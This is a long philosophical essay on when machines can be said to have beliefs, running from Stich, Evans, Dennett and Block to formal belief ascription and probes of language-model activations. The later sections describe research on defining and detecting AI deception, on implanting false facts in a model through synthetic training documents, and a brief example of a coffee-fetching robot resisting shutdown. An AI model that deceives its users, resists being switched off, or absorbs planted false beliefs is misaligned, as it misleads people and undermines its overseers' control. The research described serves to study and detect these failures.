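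In "Beliefs and Subdoxastic States" (1978), the American philosopher Stephen Stich held that beliefs can combine with a very wide range of a person's other beliefs to produce new ones, and that people can normally become aware of what they believe. He called states that carry information without meeting these conditions *subdoxastic*, meaning below the level of belief.

His hard case is the rules of grammar, which many linguists think speakers have stored and use whenever they hear a sentence. Suppose a woman has stored a rule, r, in this way, and comes to believe that if r is a rule of English, then a famous linguist is mistaken. If she also *believed* that r is a rule, she would conclude that the linguist is mistaken. But she doesn't draw that conclusion, because the stored rule is available only to the part of her mind that deals with sentences.

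Ann's record in the time-sharing system may be just as isolated. If only the program that schedules jobs reads it, the record can only lead to a refusal. A programmer can add a routine that warns people who are over quota, and another that sends their managers a report. Each routine gives the record one more thing to combine with, but Stich's "very wide range" is too vague to settle how many are enough.

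McCarthy's criterion about obvious consequences is weaker than Stich's requirement. McCarthy wanted the set of ascribed beliefs to contain the obvious consequences of each belief, whereas Stich wanted the belief to help produce them. We can ascribe both "Ann is over quota" and "Ann may not run a job" to the system even if no step inside it leads from one to the other.

McCarthy made a distinction like Stich's when he discussed the laws of logic. One of these laws, *modus ponens*, lets us infer q from p and "if p then q". Many programs of the 1970s could use it, but McCarthy denied that they believed it. He thought a program could believe it only if its language had sentences about sentences and it could reason about its own ability to use new facts. So in his view, a machine could behave in accordance with a belief without having it.

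### Recombining the parts of a thought

The thought that Ann is over quota has parts that can occur in other thoughts. In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), the philosopher Gareth Evans turned this into a condition on thinking, which he called the Generality Constraint. Someone who can think that a is F can also think that a is G, for every property G they have an idea of, and that b is F, for every object b they can think about. Anyone who can think that Ann is over quota and that Ben is at terminal 3 must also be able to think that Ben is over quota and that Ann is at terminal 3.

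The constraint distinguishes a system that has concepts from one that has only a list of responses. With 1,000 users and 50 properties, there are 50,000 possible thoughts that a particular user has a particular property. A system with concepts needs 1,050 abilities to think them all, one for each user and one for each property, whereas a system without concepts needs 50,000 separate entries.

The thermostat seems to pass the test because it has beliefs about only one thing, the room, and it can believe that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, so no combination is missing. To exclude it, we have to require that the combinations come from separate abilities. The thermostat has no such abilities, as McCarthy accepted when he said that the structure of "The room is too cold" belongs to our language and not to the thermostat.

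Chess programs are an intermediate case. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett used them in 1971 to explain why we ascribe beliefs and goals to machines. McCarthy thought Dennett had credited them with too much. Their beliefs were almost always about particular positions, and McCarthy blamed many of their weaknesses on this. Programs of that time could represent a pawn on any square, but not the thought that Black has a backward pawn and that White may be able to cramp Black's position by putting pressure on it. They could recombine pieces and squares freely but could not form general thoughts about them, so whether they met Evans's constraint depended on which concepts we credited them with.

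Evans was willing to deny that animals have beliefs. In a 1981 essay, he compared a person who believes that some food is poisonous with a rat that has learned to avoid it. The person can use the belief to stay healthy, to warn a friend or to murder an enemy, depending on what else they believe and want. The rat's state leads only to avoidance, so Evans did not count it as a belief. McCarthy wanted a theory that covers the child who says that Fido thinks the bone is in her left hand. Fido may also be able to think that the ball is in her left hand and that the bone is under the chair, but nobody checks this before ascribing a belief to a dog. This suggests that the constraint describes rich cases of belief and is not part of what we ordinarily mean by "belief".

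### Beliefs that act separately

Suppose the time-sharing system has recorded both that Ann is over quota and that her tape drive is broken. It refuses her job after reading only the first record. We can say that it refused because of her quota and not because of the drive, although either would have been a reason. We ordinarily explain people's actions the same way. A woman may have two good reasons for going to her office and go because of only one of them.

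William Ramsey (a different philosopher from Frank Ramsey), Stich and Joseph Garon argued in 1990 that this feature of beliefs could turn out not to exist. Their argument drew on connectionist models, in which a network of simple units stores what it has learned in the strengths of the connections between units. They trained a small network to answer "true" or "false" to sixteen sentences, such as "Dogs have fur". Every connection helped store every sentence. No part of the network was the belief that dogs have fur, and it made no sense to ask whether that belief or another had caused a given answer. They concluded that if the human mind works like this, there are no beliefs.

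That conclusion follows only if acting separately is part of what "belief" means. Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, doubted that it definitely is or definitely isn't. He divided what people assume about a theoretical term into three groups. For belief, we might fill them in like this:

| Group | Example for belief | If nothing fits the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| definitely part of the definition | beliefs combine with desires to guide action | there are no beliefs |
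| perhaps part of it | beliefs act separately | it is indeterminate whether there are beliefs |
| definitely not part of it | most people's beliefs about dogs are true | there are beliefs, but we were wrong about them |

The middle group causes trouble only if the states that guide our actions don't act separately. Papineau did not think the connectionists were right about the mind, but he held that if they were, our present use of "belief" would not settle whether beliefs exist. By 1991 Stich had become more cautious and also denied that there was a fact of the matter.

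We would then have to decide how to use the word from now on, and Papineau thought that no evidence could make one decision right. He gave the example of electricity and caloric, the supposed substance of heat, which scientists once thought were both fluids that flow between bodies. They later found that neither is a fluid. The discoveries were alike, but we now say that electricity exists and caloric doesn't. He suspected that the difference depended on whether the scientists wanted to continue a tradition or break with it.

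Papineau suggested sorting assumptions into these groups by asking speakers what they would say if an assumption turned out to be false. They might say that there are no such things, that they aren't sure, or that the things exist but differ from what they had thought. We could ask the same about a state that never takes part in inference. If most people weren't sure, Papineau's view would imply that it is indeterminate whether a thermostat has beliefs, and Searle and McCarthy would both have been too confident.

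Block (1978), in *Troubles with Functionalism*, described a case that counts against making separateness a strict requirement. We meet Martians, trade with them, read their novels and study their philosophy journals. Then psychologists from both planets find that Martian minds differ from ours wherever a designer of minds would have had a choice. One species may reason with many rules and few axioms, for example, and the other with few rules and many axioms. Block thought it would be crude chauvinism to conclude that Martians don't think or want anything. If it turned out that Martians also had no separately acting beliefs, few people would stop saying that they believed their own scientific results.

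### Richer connections to the world

Dennett (1981) argues in *True Believers* that a system has beliefs if we can reliably predict what it will do by treating it as a rational agent, and he avoids listing requirements. To make such a prediction, we work out what the system ought to believe and want in its situation and expect it to act accordingly. Treating a lectern as believing that it is in the best possible place and wanting to stay there gains us nothing, because we already knew that it would stay there. McCarthy's economy rule excludes stones for the same reason.

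Dennett's view gives a better answer to Searle's second premise than McCarthy's reply does. An observer has to choose to predict a system's behavior by treating it as an agent, but whether the predictions come true depends on the system. Someone who treats a hurricane as an agent, for example, will forecast its path less well than a meteorologist.

The thermostat passes this test in a small way, but Dennett pointed out that little determines what its states are about. If we connect the same device to a float and a tap, it will control the water level in a tank, and with other connections it could regulate the speed of a train. The device is the same in each case, so all we can say is that it believes *something* is too low. The quota program and the drinks machine illustrate the same point, since they have the same table of states.

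Now suppose we add to the thermostat's connections by giving it a camera that can pick out people huddled and shivering, a microphone through which people can tell it that they are cold, and enough geography to conclude that a house in Winnipeg in December probably needs heating. We can't connect this device to a water tank and expect it to work, because shivering people and Canadian winters have nothing to do with the water level. As we add connections, the device's internal organization fits fewer subjects. In a rich enough system, only one interpretation will be left in practice, although Dennett thought that others would always be possible in principle.

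Dennett's account makes belief a matter of degree, because there is no point at which the thermostat starts to have real beliefs as it gains more links between its states and to the world. The account also shows that what a state is about and whether it is a belief are related questions, since both depend on these links. But even a lifetime of rich links doesn't rule out every rival interpretation, such as one on which a woman believes in nothing outside the bubble around her.

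### A machine that looks up its answers

If predictable behaviour is enough for belief, then what goes on inside a system doesn't matter. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block defended the opposite view, which he called psychologism, that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it. Two systems could be alike in everything they do and would do, but differ in intelligence because they process information differently.

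Block's example is a machine that can hold a typed conversation for an hour. Its programmers have listed every possible conversation of that length in which one side's remarks are sensible. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a conversation in the list that begins with it and prints the next line. When they type another, it finds a conversation that begins with all three lines so far and again prints the next one. It can discuss Ann's quota as well as any person can, but it only looks up lines in the list. Block concluded that the intelligence belonged to the programmers and that the machine had none.

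Nobody could build a machine that stores a reply for every possible conversation. If the other person chooses among just 1,000 remarks at each of 20 turns, there are 1,000²⁰ = 10⁶⁰ conversations, billions of times the number of atoms in the earth. So any real system that behaves the same way must work differently. But the machine is still a problem for someone who defines belief by behaviour, because a definition should also give the right answer in cases that never occur.

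*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processes. The machine only says what its programmers told it to say, like a suitor repeating poetry that a friend whispers to him. The comparison is apt, but a listener who hears only the words can't tell the suitor from a real poet without knowing about the friend. If the origin of the words counts as part of behaviour, then "behaviour" includes much of what Block wanted to call processing.

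The machine is a serious problem for β. Let B ascribe to it, at each stage of a conversation, whatever a sensible person who had made its remarks would believe. These beliefs are as consistent as a person's, include their obvious consequences and the machine's assertions, and change when the other person communicates something. B also has the advantage of economy, since "it believes what it has just told us" is far shorter than the list of conversations. McCarthy wanted internal changes to count as changes of belief. The machine changes internally only by moving to a new place in the list, and B can match a change of belief to each move.

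So the machine meets the seven criteria, though most people would say it believes nothing. To exclude it, McCarthy would need a criterion about how its beliefs produce its replies, and the requirements of Stich and Evans are good candidates. The entry for "Ann is over quota, so may she run a job?" has no connection with the entry for "Ben is over quota, so may he run a job?", so a programmer could change one without changing the other. Chalmers's requirement of separate parts would also exclude the machine, because the machine's state has only one component, its place in the list.

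### A population organized like a brain

Block's other counterexample has plenty of internal structure. In *Troubles with Functionalism*, he imagines that the government of China organizes a billion people to do the work of one human brain for an hour. Satellites display a letter that stands for the current state. Each person has a two-way radio and a single task, such as "when the letter is G and input 17 arrives, send output 191 and change the letter to M". The radios connect the people to an artificial body, which behaves just as you would. According to the simplest version of functionalism, this system is in the same mental states as you.

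Block thought this absurd, and he answered several objections:

- *The system lasts only an hour.* What matters is how it would respond to any input during that hour, and each person's instructions settle that.
- *It would be far too slow.* We might meet intelligent aliens who seem to move only when we film them and speed up the film, and nobody would conclude from this that they had no minds.
- *A flood on the Yangtze could disrupt it.* A bomb could disrupt a computer too, and neither event is an input to the program.
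- *Its parts already have minds.* Putnam had excluded such systems by stipulating that nothing that feels pain can consist of parts that could feel pain separately. Block imagined tiny people who fly spaceships the size of electrons and protons so skilfully that the ships behave exactly like ordinary matter. If you lived among this matter for a few years, your body would come to consist of it, and you would think and feel as before.

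Block granted that a brain's grey tissue looks no more likely than a crowd to have a mind. But he argued that we have overwhelming evidence of minds in brains, because we know that we have both brains and experiences, and none for crowds. He added that we can explain the crowd's winces without supposing that it feels pain, since its organizers designed it to copy ours.

These arguments are much stronger for pain than for belief. Block mainly doubted whether there is anything it is like to be the system. He granted that a system copying our detailed psychology would share whatever mental states psychology deals with. His doubt about the system's beliefs therefore applies mainly to a crowd that copies only the common-sense roles, which is all Lewis required. Even then, the body would take an umbrella when the forecast was bad, because of a state that also led it to cancel a picnic and warn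 its friends. That state meets the requirements of Dretske, Stich and Evans. McCarthy said he would ascribe mental qualities separately, not as parts of a single concept of mind, so he could credit the system with beliefs and leave open whether it feels anything.

### Describing what goes in and what comes out

Both of Block's systems must count as having the same inputs and outputs as a person, which raises the question of how a definition should describe inputs and outputs. Block argued that every description includes either too many systems or too few.

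We could number the inputs and outputs (input 1, input 2, output 1 and so on). Then a rich sheikh could take control of Bolivia's economy and arrange its finances so that they had the same pattern of states as his own mind. One of his sensations might correspond to the fifth time derivative of the balance of payments. Block took it as given that the economy of Bolivia has no mental states, however strangely someone manipulates it.

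If we describe outputs as movements of arms and legs, we exclude intelligent creatures that are shaped like snakes or that communicate with magnetic fields. If we describe them as signals in nerves, we exclude every machine. We could write a separate description for each species and join them with "or", but this wouldn't tell us what the species have in common. Functionalists also reject theories of that form when their opponents propose them.

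Block's last example is meant to show that no physical description of outputs will work. In it, a fire has burned you so badly that you can communicate only through your brain's electrical activity. An exciting thought produces a dot in Morse code, and a dull thought produces a dash. Your brain is part of your output device. Functionalists say that mental states have no physical description in common, because so many different things can fill their roles. If they are right, outputs that consist partly of mental states have none in common either.

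Lewis could reply that the burned person belongs to a population whose members typically speak and move, as the madman belongs to a population in which pain has its usual effects. This reply works for an injured human, but not for a species that has always communicated that way. He could also describe an output by its effects on the world instead of by the limb that moves, as he did with the footballer's kick. That would help with snakes and magnetic fields, since digging up a bone is the same result whatever does the digging. It would help less with the Morse code, which has its effect only because other people can read it.

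McCarthy's criteria avoid both faults by describing inputs as observations and communications, and outputs as assertions and as actions that further goals. None of these terms refers to limbs or nerves. Bolivia fails to meet the criteria because a change in its balance of payments is not an observation of an apple, even if the sheikh has decided that it should correspond to one. But Block objected that functionalists can't use words for actions, because they set out to define the mental in terms that are not mental, and "assertion" has the same drawback. McCarthy can accept the objection if β only spells out a concept that we already have, but Lewis can't, because his method requires old terms that don't depend on the new ones. Block offered the dilemma as a challenge, not a proof, and asked anyone who thinks there is a suitable description to say what it might be.

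### Four systems compared

The requirements give different results for the thermostat, the time-sharing system, Block's look-up machine and McCarthy's program that stores sentences and reasons with them:

| | Thermostat | Time-sharing system | Look-up machine | Sentence-storing reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McCarthy's criteria | mostly, but it draws no conclusions | yes | yes | yes |
| Can be wrong (Dretske) | yes, if its function is to indicate the room's temperature | yes, about Ann's hours | doubtful, since it detects nothing except text | yes |
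| Joins in inference (Stich) | no | only where someone wrote a routine | no | yes |
| Recombinable concepts (Evans) | no | partly, since each user has the same kinds of record | no | yes, within its language |
| Separately acting beliefs (Ramsey, Stich and Garon) | no, it has one belief at a time | yes | no | yes |
| Connections that narrow the subject (Dennett) | very few | some, through logins, accounts and tape drives | almost none | depends on its sources of information |

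Searle's argument requires a threshold separating believers from everything else. Inference is the best place to set it, because it excludes the thermostat and the look-up machine and includes the reasoner, without referring to neurons. But the time-sharing system falls near the threshold, and requiring any exact number of routines would be arbitrary. A strict threshold might also exclude the case in which ascribing beliefs is most useful, since ascribing beliefs to the system can help someone find out why Ann's job won't run even if the system isn't good at inference.

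Dennett's alternative, that belief is a matter of degree, fits the time-sharing system better, because each new routine or source of information makes the system slightly more of a believer. But the table suggests that there is more than one scale. The time-sharing system has thousands of records that act separately and does hardly any inference, while a chess program calculates a great deal and has almost no general beliefs. We can compare how close two machines are to a human believer in particular respects, but often not overall.

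McCarthy expected this. He wrote that present machines have "rather varied little minds", and he refused to answer objections of the form "unless it also does X, it has no mental qualities". His later advice to study the cases on which nearly everyone agrees is sensible for dogs and colleagues, but it is hard to reconcile with his use of the thermostat, on which people don't agree. He could defend the thermostat the way he defended zero, as a simple case that a formal theory should cover even if it is a poor starting point.

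The look-up machine is harder for him to exclude. In conversation it behaves exactly like people whose beliefs nobody doubts, so someone who studied only those people, and only from the outside, would count it as a believer too. To explain why it isn't one, we have to say how a belief produces what a believer says, and that takes at least one requirement on internal structure that is missing from McCarthy's list.

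## Later formal definitions and their tests on language models

McCarthy regretted that his criteria were too informal for AI programs to use. In the 1990s, the computer scientists Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz developed an exact version of his approach. In *Belief Ascription and Mental-level Modelling* (1994), they asked what links a machine's beliefs to its program or physical parts, and when we can treat a machine as having beliefs. They answered both by looking at what the machine does.

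### Working out beliefs from behaviour

Brafman and Tennenholtz, in *Action Prediction Using a Mental-Level Model*, describe a machine and its surroundings with six components:

- A *local state* is the machine's own internal state, including whatever it has observed.
- A *possible world* is a local state together with a state of the environment that could occur with it.
- A *protocol* assigns an action to each local state.
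- A *belief assignment* gives, for each local state, the set of worlds that the machine considers plausible. This set is never empty.
- A *utility function* gives a number to each possible course of events, with higher numbers for better ones.
- A *decision criterion* chooses between actions when their results depend on which world is the real one. *Maximin*, for example, chooses the action whose worst result is best, while the *principle of indifference* chooses the action with the best average result.

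The machine believes whatever is true in all the worlds it considers plausible. The *agency hypothesis* is that the machine always follows a protocol that is best by its decision criterion, given its utilities and its plausible worlds. To ascribe beliefs to a machine, we take its utilities and decision criterion as given and look for a belief assignment under which its behaviour fits the hypothesis.

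Suppose the time-sharing system has to decide whether to start Ann's job. Starting is worth 10 if the tape drive works and −20 if it is broken, and waiting is worth 0. If the system uses maximin, its beliefs lead to these actions:

| Worlds the system considers plausible | Worst result of starting | Worst result of waiting | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| the drive works | 10 | 0 | start |
| the drive is broken | −20 | 0 | wait |
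| both | −20 | 0 | wait |

If the system starts the job, it must believe that the drive works. If it waits, it may believe that the drive is broken or have no opinion. The *most general* belief assignment is the one that makes the fewest assumptions, which when it waits is that the system has no opinion.

The answer depends on the decision criterion. If the loss from a failed job were only 5, a system that used the principle of indifference would start the job even with no opinion about the drive, because the average result would be 2.5. Starting the job would then no longer show that the system believed the drive worked.

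Their own example is a robot looking for a can in one of three places, A, B or C. The utility of a search is 30 minus the number of metres the robot travels. A is about 11 metres away and B is about 4 metres from A, so a robot that goes to A first gets 19 if the can is there and 15 if it is at B. An observer sees the robot set off towards a point between A and B. If the robot considered only one place plausible, it would head straight there, and if it considered all three plausible, it would keep nearer the middle. The observer concludes that the robot believes the can is at A or B, and can then predict that it will keep going until it can see which of the two places holds the can, and that it will turn towards B if it sees the can there.

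This method takes a machine's goals as known, so it doesn't have to determine beliefs and goals at the same time. The justification is that people design machines for a purpose, so a machine acts as an agent of its designer. The method depends heavily on the goals being fixed. If we could also choose the utilities, we could give every course of events the same value. All protocols would then be equally good, and any belief assignment would fit any machine.

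### When we can ascribe beliefs

Once we know a machine's goals, there may be no beliefs we can ascribe to it. Suppose the time-sharing system can also cancel Ann's job, and cancelling is worth −1 whether or not the drive works. Waiting is better in both cases, so if the system cancels the job, no belief about the drive makes this the best action. Brafman and Tennenholtz (1997), in *Modeling agents as qualitative decision makers*, identify a class of "goal-seeking" agents to which we can ascribe beliefs given their goals. They also propose two criteria for choosing between models that fit, and show when these leave only one. Brafman and Tennenholtz (1996), in *On the Foundations of Qualitative Decision Theory*, give a representation theorem like those for expected utility, using two axioms about choices to characterize the behaviour that a maximin model can describe.

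To predict what a machine will do next, we also need to know how its beliefs change. Brafman and Tennenholtz call a belief assignment *admissible* if new information removes the worlds it contradicts and leaves the other plausible worlds as they were. If the robot considers A and B plausible and finds A empty, it must then believe that the can is at B. It can start again with a different set of worlds only when new information contradicts everything it considered plausible. Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that if a machine remembers all its past states, admissible beliefs amount to a ranking of the possible starting worlds. If A and B share the top rank and C comes below them, the robot believes that the can is in one of the highest-ranked places it has not ruled out.

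They also prove that if we can ascribe beliefs to a machine at the start and whenever it has to restart, we can ascribe admissible beliefs to it at all times. The proof assumes that the machine obeys the *sure-thing principle*: if it prefers an action when it considers one set of worlds plausible, and also when it considers another set plausible, it prefers that action when it considers both sets plausible. So for these machines, requiring admissible change rules out rival ascriptions without ruling out any machine that we could otherwise model.

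This account makes three of McCarthy's criteria exact. The agency hypothesis replaces the criterion that a machine should do what it believes will achieve its goals, admissibility replaces reasonable change, and the preference for the most general belief assignment replaces economy. The more worlds a machine considers plausible, the fewer statements are true in all of them, so the most general assignment ascribes the fewest beliefs that fit the behaviour. McCarthy did not define what it means for beliefs to "account for" behaviour. Here, they do so if the behaviour is the best choice given those beliefs. A stone can do only one thing, so every belief assignment fits its behaviour, and the most general one gives it no beliefs about its surroundings.

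The account makes two other criteria stricter than McCarthy wanted. A machine believes all the logical consequences of its beliefs. Its beliefs also can't contradict one another, so we can't say that a system with conflicting billing and scheduling files believes the contents of both. The account has no separate criteria for assertions or introspection. It treats printing a sentence like any other action, and a machine that prints replies from a list can qualify as easily as one that reasons.

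### Belief and intention in causal games

Francis Rhys Ward and his colleagues at Imperial College London needed exact definitions of belief and intention to define deception. They used structural causal games, which are diagrams of variables joined by arrows from causes to effects. Some variables are the players' decisions, and others are their utilities. As in McCarthy's theory of counterfactuals, we can change one variable and calculate what would follow.

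According to Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, an agent believes a proposition φ if:

1. it acts as though it had observed that φ is true
2. it would have acted differently if it had observed that φ is false.

They give the example of a war game between two agents, S and T. S is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and only S knows which. S defends or retreats, and T sees this before deciding whether to attack. T gets 1 for attacking a weak S or leaving a strong S alone, and 0 otherwise. S gets 2 if T doesn't attack, plus 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

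Suppose T attacks only if S retreats. A weak S then gets 2 by defending and 1 by retreating, so S defends whether it is strong or weak. T therefore learns nothing about S's strength by watching, and does best by not attacking. When S is weak, T falsely believes that S is strong, because T acts as it would if it had observed that S was strong, and would have attacked if it had observed that S was weak.

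S defends whether it is strong or weak, so by the same definition it has no belief about its own strength, even though it can observe that strength. McCarthy's example of a man too polite to speak his mind raises the same difficulty.

The definition also fails McCarthy's criterion about obvious consequences. Suppose it is raining with probability 0.95, independently of whether S is strong, and T can't see the weather. If T learned that "S is strong and it is raining" was false, the probability that S was weak would rise to 0.1/0.145, or about 0.69, and T would attack. So by the definition, T believes that S is strong and it is raining. But T does not believe that it is raining, because the weather alone makes no difference to what T does.

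The definition keeps the connection between belief and goals, since agents choose their policies to increase their utility. Under it, an agent cannot believe both a proposition and its negation, and a stone has no beliefs because it would never have acted differently. The definition includes nothing about introspection or how beliefs should change. An agent S deceives another agent T if S intentionally causes T's decision and T has a false belief that S does not share. McCarthy's criterion about assertions allowed an exception for machines with a goal that involves lying, and this definition of deception makes that exception precise. A program can check whether a policy is deceptive under the definition. When Sahbane and colleagues trained S with a filter that rejected deceptive policies, S learned to retreat when weak.

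The group's definition of intention, from *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024), is that an agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if some other action would be just as good for it, provided that the other action was guaranteed to cause the same outcome. For example, if Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and the fire destroys Alice's car, he intends to get the money but not to destroy the car. He would no longer want to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, but he would still want to if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

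This handles a case that McCarthy's sufficient condition gets wrong. The time-sharing system runs Ann's job late but could run it on time by delaying Ben's. If Ann's job were certain to be late anyway, delaying Ben's too would only make things worse, so the system does not intend to delay Ann's job.

The definition becomes more complicated when an agent has several reasons for acting. Suppose Alice donates to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to pay less tax, and the charity also sends her a newsletter. Each of the three benefits is worth 2 to her and the donation costs 3, so donating is worth 3. If she were guaranteed one benefit without donating, keeping her money would be worth only 2, but with two benefits guaranteed it would be worth 4. Ward and colleagues therefore look for the smallest sets of outcomes that, if guaranteed, would make the alternative at least as good.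 Alice intends all three benefits because each belongs to such a set, but she doesn't intend the newsletter, which belongs to none. A further refinement deals with outcomes that happen by chance in some circumstances.

An agent's intentions depend on its own causal model of the world. In one example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis's model has separate variables for the uncle and the pedestrian, so he doesn't intend to kill his uncle by running over the pedestrian. Likewise, the man who fires a gun he believes is unloaded doesn't intend to shoot anyone, because in his model pulling the trigger doesn't cause a shooting. The definition also implies that a robot sent to fetch coffee intends the necessary steps, including resisting anyone who tries to switch it off first. But the definition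 takes the agent's beliefs as given, so we still need a way to find out what a machine believes.

### Four standards for beliefs inside a language model

A language model predicts the next word or part of a word in a text, and researchers can inspect all its internal activations. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) recommended looking for beliefs in those activations. They argued that behaviour provides too little evidence, because it isn't clear that these models have preferences and we can't pay them for accurate forecasts.

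The usual tool is a probe, a small separate program that tries to work out something about a text from the model's activations alone. Researchers train it on sentences that they know to be true or false. Most probes are linear, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of such methods, gives their form as

ŷ = g(Wh + b).

Here h is a list of activations, W and b are numbers the probe has learned, and g turns the resulting score into an answer. If there are only two activations, 3 and 1, with weights (W) of 1 and −1, and b is 0, the score is 3 − 1 = 2. A common choice of g converts this score to a probability of 0.88 that the sentence is true.

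A probe is a candidate belief predicate for one machine, although it can give an answer only about a sentence that the model is currently processing. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for judging whether what it finds is like a belief, and these standards do the job of McCarthy's β:

- *Accuracy*: on subjects where we expect the model to have true beliefs, most of the beliefs we decode should be true.
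- *Coherence*: the beliefs should be roughly consistent, extend to combinations of sentences, and stay the same when we rephrase a sentence.
- *Uniformity*: the same decoding method should work across different subjects.
- *Use*: the model should use the representation, in the way that one uses a belief, to determine its output.

They correspond to McCarthy's seven criteria as follows:

| McCarthy's criterion | Closest standard |
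|---|---|
| obvious consequences | coherence |
| reasonable change | none, since they leave change over time for later work |
| consistency | coherence |
| action towards goals | use, but without ascribing goals |
| assertions | none |
| introspection | none |
| economy | uniformity, in part |

Uniformity limits the complexity of the rule that connects internal states with beliefs, which McCarthy's economy criterion could not do. This makes it harder to fit a new rule to every case, as Putnam did with the rock. Accuracy has no counterpart in McCarthy's list. It resembles Lewis's principle of charity, but Lewis asked for the beliefs that would be reasonable given the evidence. Herrmann and Levinstein chose truth instead because it is easier to test and better explains why a model succeeds. They admit that accuracy may be the wrong standard for a model trained on specially chosen, misleading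 text.

None of the standards is enough on its own. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to be accurate, but their sentences contained no negations. Accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". The probes had apparently learned something that coincided with truth only on the original sentences. Coherence is too weak a standard because many properties other than truth satisfy it. For example, the sentences that are true in some imaginary world are just as consistent with each other as the sentences that are actually true.

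### Facts implanted by training

A good way to test for false beliefs is to implant them, so that researchers know what a model is supposed to believe. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false facts, mostly one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters. They ranged from plausible news events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse *cube* law. The researchers compared three methods:

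- They wrote 20 persuasive instructions for each fact and used whichever worked best.
- They edited the model's parameters directly.
- They trained the model further on 40,000 synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbooks, from a world in which the fact was true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

They then tested how far each belief spread to other tasks. A model taught that people usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Models that had received instructions or synthetic documents usually applied the false fact in tasks like these, but directly edited models did not.

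The instructions worked much less well when the researchers challenged the belief. They told the model that its training had included something false, asked it to criticize a text containing the fact, or had another model argue against the fact for four turns. Models that had only received instructions often gave up the belief, while models trained on documents usually kept it, except for some of the most implausible facts. Letting a different model, Qwen3-32B, reason longer before answering also made little difference.

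The researchers also trained truth probes on 200 general knowledge questions. For most facts implanted by instructions or documents, these probes classified the false version as true and the real fact as false. A stricter test used the smaller Llama 3.1 8B with 20 implanted false facts, 20 implanted true ones, and 20 non-implanted facts. The researchers trained each probe on 59 of these subjects and tested it on the remaining one. These probes identified most of the implanted false facts and failed only on the most plausible ones that the model had learned from documents. The failures included all the events dated after the model's original training data ended and three of the five dated before.

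A probe's ability to tell implanted facts apart doesn't show that the model disbelieves them, because the probe may have detected something else about the documents, such as how often they used words expressing surprise. Slocum and colleagues tried to control for this by including implanted *true* facts, but did not think they had excluded every such difference.

When a model's instructions state a false fact, the standard probe indicates that the model believes it, but the model often abandons the fact when someone argues with it. This is a problem for anyone who relies on a probe alone, because the model might be going along with the instruction for the sake of the conversation. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) tries to distinguish a model that merely plays a role from one that has adopted it.

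### Whether the model uses what a probe finds

Slocum and colleagues did not test whether changing the representations their probes detected would change the model's behavior. Without such a test, we can't tell whether the model uses the information. A layer may contain information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses, just as a time-sharing system might keep an old record of Ann's quota that the scheduler never reads.

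In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested this on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a model with 9 billion parameters. They showed it 1,600 statements and told it to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. They divided its activations into 16,384 "features" that another network had learned to distinguish. They then ranked the features in two ways, by how closely they matched the direction used by a truth probe and by how much small changes in them affected the model's answer. The two rankings shared only 2 of their top 16 features and 22 of their top 200. Chance would produce far less overlap, but most of the features that best matched the probe's direction were not among those that most affected the model's answer.

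Next they removed groups of features and counted how often the answer changed. Removing features high in both rankings changed between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that only the probe ranked highly changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the removal had not simply broken it. The difference shrank to 12.2% against 8.5% when they chose the features using half the statements and tested them on the other half.

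Even the shared features may not be beliefs. When the researchers removed 16 of them, 86 of 800 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way. A model trying to deceive should answer "False" because it believes a statement is true, so removing that belief should make it say "True" more often. Instead, it said "False" more often, which suggests that these features push the model towards the word "True". This evidence is not decisive, because the model still answered correctly 40% of the time and so did not follow the instruction consistently.

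Other experiments changed a supposed belief instead of removing it. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) replaced a model's belief about one of four features that mattered to a recommendation, using the average activations from 500 cases in which that belief was strong. If the model uses the belief, its recommendation should change in exactly the cases where a perfect reasoner's would. One model, BayesLM, got this right 77% of the time, while another, OracleLM, scored 52%, which is close to chance. Even in BayesLM, a probe could find the belief in upper layers where changing it no longer affected the recommendation.

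The standards of uniformity and use may also favour different candidates, since the representation that is easiest to decode across all kinds of statement may not be the one that best controls what the model does. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that Llama-8B had a general direction for truth as well as directions specific to certain kinds of statement. When the researchers shifted the model's internal values along each direction and tested it on 1,024 factual questions, the specific directions affected its behaviour much more.

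### Coherence across prompts and across questions

Another approach looks for a belief that explains many different answers, without using internal representations. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested a range of models on three questions, with 500 cases of each: whether a patient had kidney disease, whether a player in a game was secretly the werewolf, and which of two experimental conditions would produce the higher result. For each case, they used 16 different prompts, some to elicit a probability and others to elicit a decision, such as whether to accept a bet at certain odds.

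They supposed that the model had a single degree of belief, z, between 0 and 1, for each case. They estimated z from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For bets and similar decisions, one version of their formula is

logit Pr(a = 1 | z) = α + β[logit(z) − logit(τ)],

where logit(x) is the natural logarithm of x/(1 − x), and τ is the degree of belief at which the model should switch from one action to the other. The number β in this formula has nothing to do with McCarthy's criteria. It measures how strictly the model keeps to the threshold. Take a bet worth accepting if the probability is above one third, and let α be 0:

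| Degree of belief | Chance of accepting if β = 1 | Chance of accepting if β = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 75% | 99% |
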